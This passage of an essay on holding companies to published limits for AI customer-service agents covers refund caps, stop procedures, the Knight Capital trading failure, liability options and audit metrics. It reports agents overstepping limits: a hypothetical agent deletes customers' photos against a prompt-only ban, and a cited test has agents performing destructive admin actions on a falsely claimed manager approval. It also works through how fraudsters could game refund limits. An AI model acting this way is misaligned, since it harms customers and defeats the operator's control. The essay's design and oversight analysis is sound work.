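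The expiry rule also has to remove some of the agent's access. If only the document lapses, the agent will keep making refunds under limits that nobody has checked since the last update. In the rewritten version, the agent loses the refund tool and employees handle requests until the tests pass. The retailer can decide in advance which tests a small update has to pass, as with the FDA's change control plans, so that routine changes cause only a short interruption.

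### A $2 million limit that was not connected to anything

The stop procedure and the expiry rule draw on a failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On August 1, 2012, software that was supposed to fill 212 customer orders sent millions of orders to stock exchanges in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and orders sent to that server activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the old code that was supposed to stop the software once an order was filled, and had not tested whether it still worked.

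Knight had a written limit of $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any control that could stop new orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits. Before trading opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and it had no procedure for halting the software when it malfunctioned.

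Knight had also reviewed its controls. According to the SEC (2013), the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The rule that Knight broke already required much of what the rewritten declaration contains. As SEC staff explain, brokers must have controls that prevent orders above preset totals, keep those controls under their own "direct and exclusive control", and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's certificate for 2012 left out the required statement, and nobody corrected it before the accident. A legal duty and a responsible executive were not enough without a working control. One failure can't show how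 often such controls prevent losses, but it shows how quickly software can exceed a limit that people must enforce by hand.

Companies that use AI customer service agents are quite likely to need a stop procedure. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders in which 74% said they had rolled back or shut down such an agent. Sinch, which sells customer communication software, commissioned the survey. A shutdown may also mean only that an agent was unhelpful.

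### The same fraud under both versions

Suppose a group of fraudsters learns about the repeated refunds. They buy 60 cameras for $1,000 each from independent sellers and, on a Saturday evening, start asking for five $200 refunds on every order. By then the agent has paid $4,000 in ordinary refunds that day. The sellers' contract lets the retailer deduct any refund within its published limits, as long as the retailer takes reasonable care.

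Under the rewritten version, each order produces one refund and four refusals. If the group works through its orders one at a time, the 20th refusal comes on the fifth order and the refund tool switches off.

| | Weak version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| What the software blocks | Nothing, because all 300 refunds are within the limit | 20 refunds, then all the rest |
| When the retailer finds out | When sellers complain about their monthly statements | That evening, when the tool alerts the owner |
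| What a court could establish | Every refund met the published limit | Which limits were working, when someone last tested them and how fast the owner responded |
| Who pays | Sellers lose $60,000 unless they prove carelessness | Sellers lose $1,000, unless the retailer agrees to cover it |

The log could help the retailer under the weak version. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts use an agent's log to check, among other things, whether the harmful step was within the agent's declared scope and permissions. All 300 refunds were, so the sellers would have to argue that the limit itself was careless. They could cite Mukherjee and Chang, who argue that easily bypassed safeguards are an unreasonable design choice when stronger ones were feasible. Adding up the refunds on an order is feasible, so the sellers might win, but they would have to pay lawyers and probably an expert to recover about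 $1,000 per order.

Suppose the retailer publishes the rewritten version but never builds the order limit or the other controls, and the agent again pays out $60,000. The order limit allowed at most $200 on each of the 60 orders, or $12,000 in total, so at least $48,000 exceeded the published limit and the retailer cannot deduct it from the sellers' balances. The sellers can prove this by comparing the payment records with the declaration. A precise limit therefore protects them even when the retailer fails to enforce it, and gives the retailer a strong reason to build the control before publishing the declaration.

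The stop procedure also makes honest customers who want refunds on Saturday night wait for an employee. If false alarms are frequent, the owner may raise the threshold from 20 refusals to 200, so the retailer should record each change to the threshold and the reason for it.

### What legal effect a declaration should have

Legislators have to decide how much a good declaration should help a company in court. In the earlier case, the agent deleted customers' photos and the customers lost $90,000. Suppose they prove the retailer was careless enough to justify another $60,000 in punitive damages.

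| Legal effect | For | Against | What the retailer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | The company keeps its full incentive to prevent harm, and nobody has to certify anything | Companies may stay vague because claimants can use a precise promise against them | $150,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Companies know what to build, and victims can still win | Victims need evidence that the company holds | $150,000 if customers overcome the presumption, otherwise nothing |
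| Reduced penalties | Victims keep their full compensation | The reward is small if penalties are rare | $90,000 |
| Full immunity | Companies get the clearest rule and the largest reward | Victims bear the loss, and companies gain little from doing more than the law requires | Nothing |

If the law offers no special protection, a court can still treat a well-enforced declaration as evidence of care. This is the simplest option, but it leaves companies unsure what counts as reasonable care.

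Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a company with a qualifying declaration took reasonable care unless the victims show otherwise. The photo owners could do so with test results showing that the agent often ignored its prompt, if the court made the retailer hand over those results. The main danger is that judges might accept a declaration without checking whether it works in practice, as they often did with employers' grievance procedures.

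Reduced penalties have the best record, judging by the results of the EPA's pollution program. The Texas law on data breaches (Texas Legislature, 2025) shows how to word the condition. It bars punitive damages only if the business demonstrates that it had "implemented and maintained" a qualifying security program at the time of the breach, so a program that the business had written but abandoned would not count.

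Full immunity is hard to justify for agents. It could make sense if regulators knew exactly which precautions were best and could verify them easily, but agents and their tools change too often for that.

A reasonable compromise would be to reduce penalties under four conditions:

- The protection covers only limits that a mechanism outside the model was enforcing when the harm happened, and only the kind of harm those limits were meant to prevent.
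- The company has to prove that the mechanism was working.
- The company loses the protection if it made a false statement about the limit or failed to report an earlier incident.
- Victims can still recover all their losses.

The retailer would get no protection for the deleted photos, because its ban on deletion existed only in the prompt, and a working refund limit would not change that. But if the fraudsters got past the order limit despite the monthly tests, a regulator could reduce the retailer's fine, though the sellers could still claim their full losses.

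Several of these conditions have precedents in the Texas law, California's ban on false safety statements and the EPA's reporting rule. Nobody has tested all the conditions together, so the combination is a proposal based on evidence about some of its parts.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a more generous bargain. People affected by an agent would vote with contributions on whether it may keep running, and hardware would enforce the result by rationing the agent's computing power. A company whose agent stayed within the approved limits would have its liability capped. The hardware could provide good evidence that the agent stayed within its computing budget, but not that a refund was justified. Victims whose losses exceeded the cap might also not be fully compensated. The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, and the deletion of the retailer's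 photos might well count as irreversible.

The reporting condition could backfire if companies protected themselves by not looking for incidents. Legislators could prevent this by also requiring companies to run regular tests to qualify. They would also have to define an incident narrowly enough that reports of every refused refund don't overwhelm the regulator, but broadly enough to include near misses, since learning from those could prevent large losses.

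Reduced penalties may be enough of a reward to change what companies do, because in the earlier model a firm that remained liable needed only a small extra benefit to adopt the best level of safety. For companies that rarely face penalties, that benefit could be the protected access to accounts that Zhang and Xu propose. A certified agent that stopped meeting the standard would lose this access, so the company would have a reason to maintain its safeguards.

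### Signs that a declaration is working

The retailer, an auditor or a regulator could track a few numbers to see whether the declaration affects what the agent does:

- **Blocked attempts:** the share of planted forbidden requests that the software stops. For an exact rule such as the refund limit, anything below 100% means that something is broken.
- **Approval rates:** how often employees approve planted emails that they should reject, and how long they spend on each decision.
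- **Age of the last test:** whether someone has tested each rule since the last change to the model, the prompt or the tools. A test from two months ago is fine if nothing has changed since, but yesterday's test is out of date if the supplier updated the tool this morning.
- **Changes after incidents:** the share of incidents after which someone changed a rule, a control or a test.
- **Response to alerts:** the time between an alert and the first action by a person.
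- **Expired exceptions:** the number of temporary increases still in force after their end date.

The first two measures count only planted requests, because a clean log or a high approval rate in ordinary use proves little.

Changes made after incidents also need to be judged by whether they address the cause. The SEC found that Knight had reacted too narrowly to earlier problems and had not adequately considered their root causes. If the retailer responds to the camera fraud only by blocking the 60 accounts involved, the count of changes will rise by one, but the next group can use the same trick.

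The retailer's declaration would be theater if it listed 40 limits, employees approved every email within two seconds, the last test took place before the last two model updates, and eight incidents had led to no changes. Few real cases will be that obvious. These measures are proposals, since nobody appears to have tested whether they predict how much harm an agent does. A company could improve the numbers without making its agent safer, for example by planting only easy requests, so somebody outside the team should choose the requests.

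### Objections

Small companies may not be able to do all this. The controls are usually simple, but the knowledge needed to write them can be harder to find than programming time. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* left out ten rules for its medical agent because the researchers had no expert to tell them, for instance, which dosage units suited which drugs. A small retailer may not know how its database permissions work, even though it knows its own refund policy.

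The supplier can do much of that work by including an order limit, a daily limit and a log in the refund tool. The retailer still has to choose the amounts and test them. If testing takes an employee four hours a month at $50 an hour, it costs $2,400 a year, far less than the sellers lost in one weekend. A retailer that cannot manage this could let the agent look up orders but leave refunds to employees. Small companies also have more reason to prepare than they once did. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) notes that lawyers have recently sued small and midsize companies over data breaches, even when relatively few people were affected.

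Another objection is that people will exploit precise rules. Fraudsters who know the limits could ask for only one $200 refund per order, which the software would never refuse. In the camera fraud, they would get $2,000 that Saturday before the daily limit stopped them. More patient fraudsters could take two refunds a day, stay well below the limit and collect $146,000 in a year.

No wording can prevent this completely. *Sapien* acknowledges that even a very expressive set of rules will generally allow some inappropriate actions, because code cannot check, for example, whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. But precise rules greatly reduce what the fraudsters can gain, since the weak version let them take $60,000 in a weekend. An employee could review a random sample of refunds each week to look for the slower fraud.

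The retailer can also keep some details private. Customers need to know the $200 order limit, but not that 20 refusals switch off the tool. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming. The auditor should see the full declaration, because otherwise the retailer could quietly raise the private threshold until it had no effect.

The statement of purpose helps when the exact rules don't clearly cover a new case. Here, the purpose is that no customer should get back more than $200 without an employee's agreement. If the supplier adds store credit, that purpose covers it, even though the numerical limit on refunds does not clearly do so. The head of payments can then extend the limit to store credit before turning the feature on. Software cannot enforce the purpose directly, so the statement of purpose should supplement the exact rules rather than replace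 them.

The most serious objection to binding declarations is that companies will declare less. A retailer that would have to pay for breaking a $200 limit might go back to promising "appropriate safeguards" or publish nothing. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Anthropic's retreat from a central safety promise shows that companies sometimes abandon firm commitments, but not that fear of liability was the reason.

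Legislators could require companies to address certain subjects, as California and Illinois do, and reserve any legal benefit for limits precise enough to test. A vague declaration would then be lawful but bring no legal benefit. Companies could still choose lax limits, such as $5,000 per order, but customers and sellers could at least see the figure and compare it with a competitor's.

Companies can also write declarations so that an agent can't use any tool they leave out. The retailer would list every tool the agent may use, and the software would make all others unavailable. If the retailer listed fewer tools, its agent could do less. Stettler and colleagues' tests suggest this can matter a great deal. A simulated user falsely claimed that a manager had approved deleting some user accounts. The agent carried out a destructive administrative action in 23 of 60 runs when it had access to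 all the tools, and in none when the administrative tools were unavailable.

If an agent needs very broad access, such as the ability to run any command on a computer, the company would have to restrict the files, accounts and networks that those commands can reach, because a list of tools would not solve the problem. A customer service agent does a narrower job, so the retailer using it can reasonably be expected to list everything it needs.
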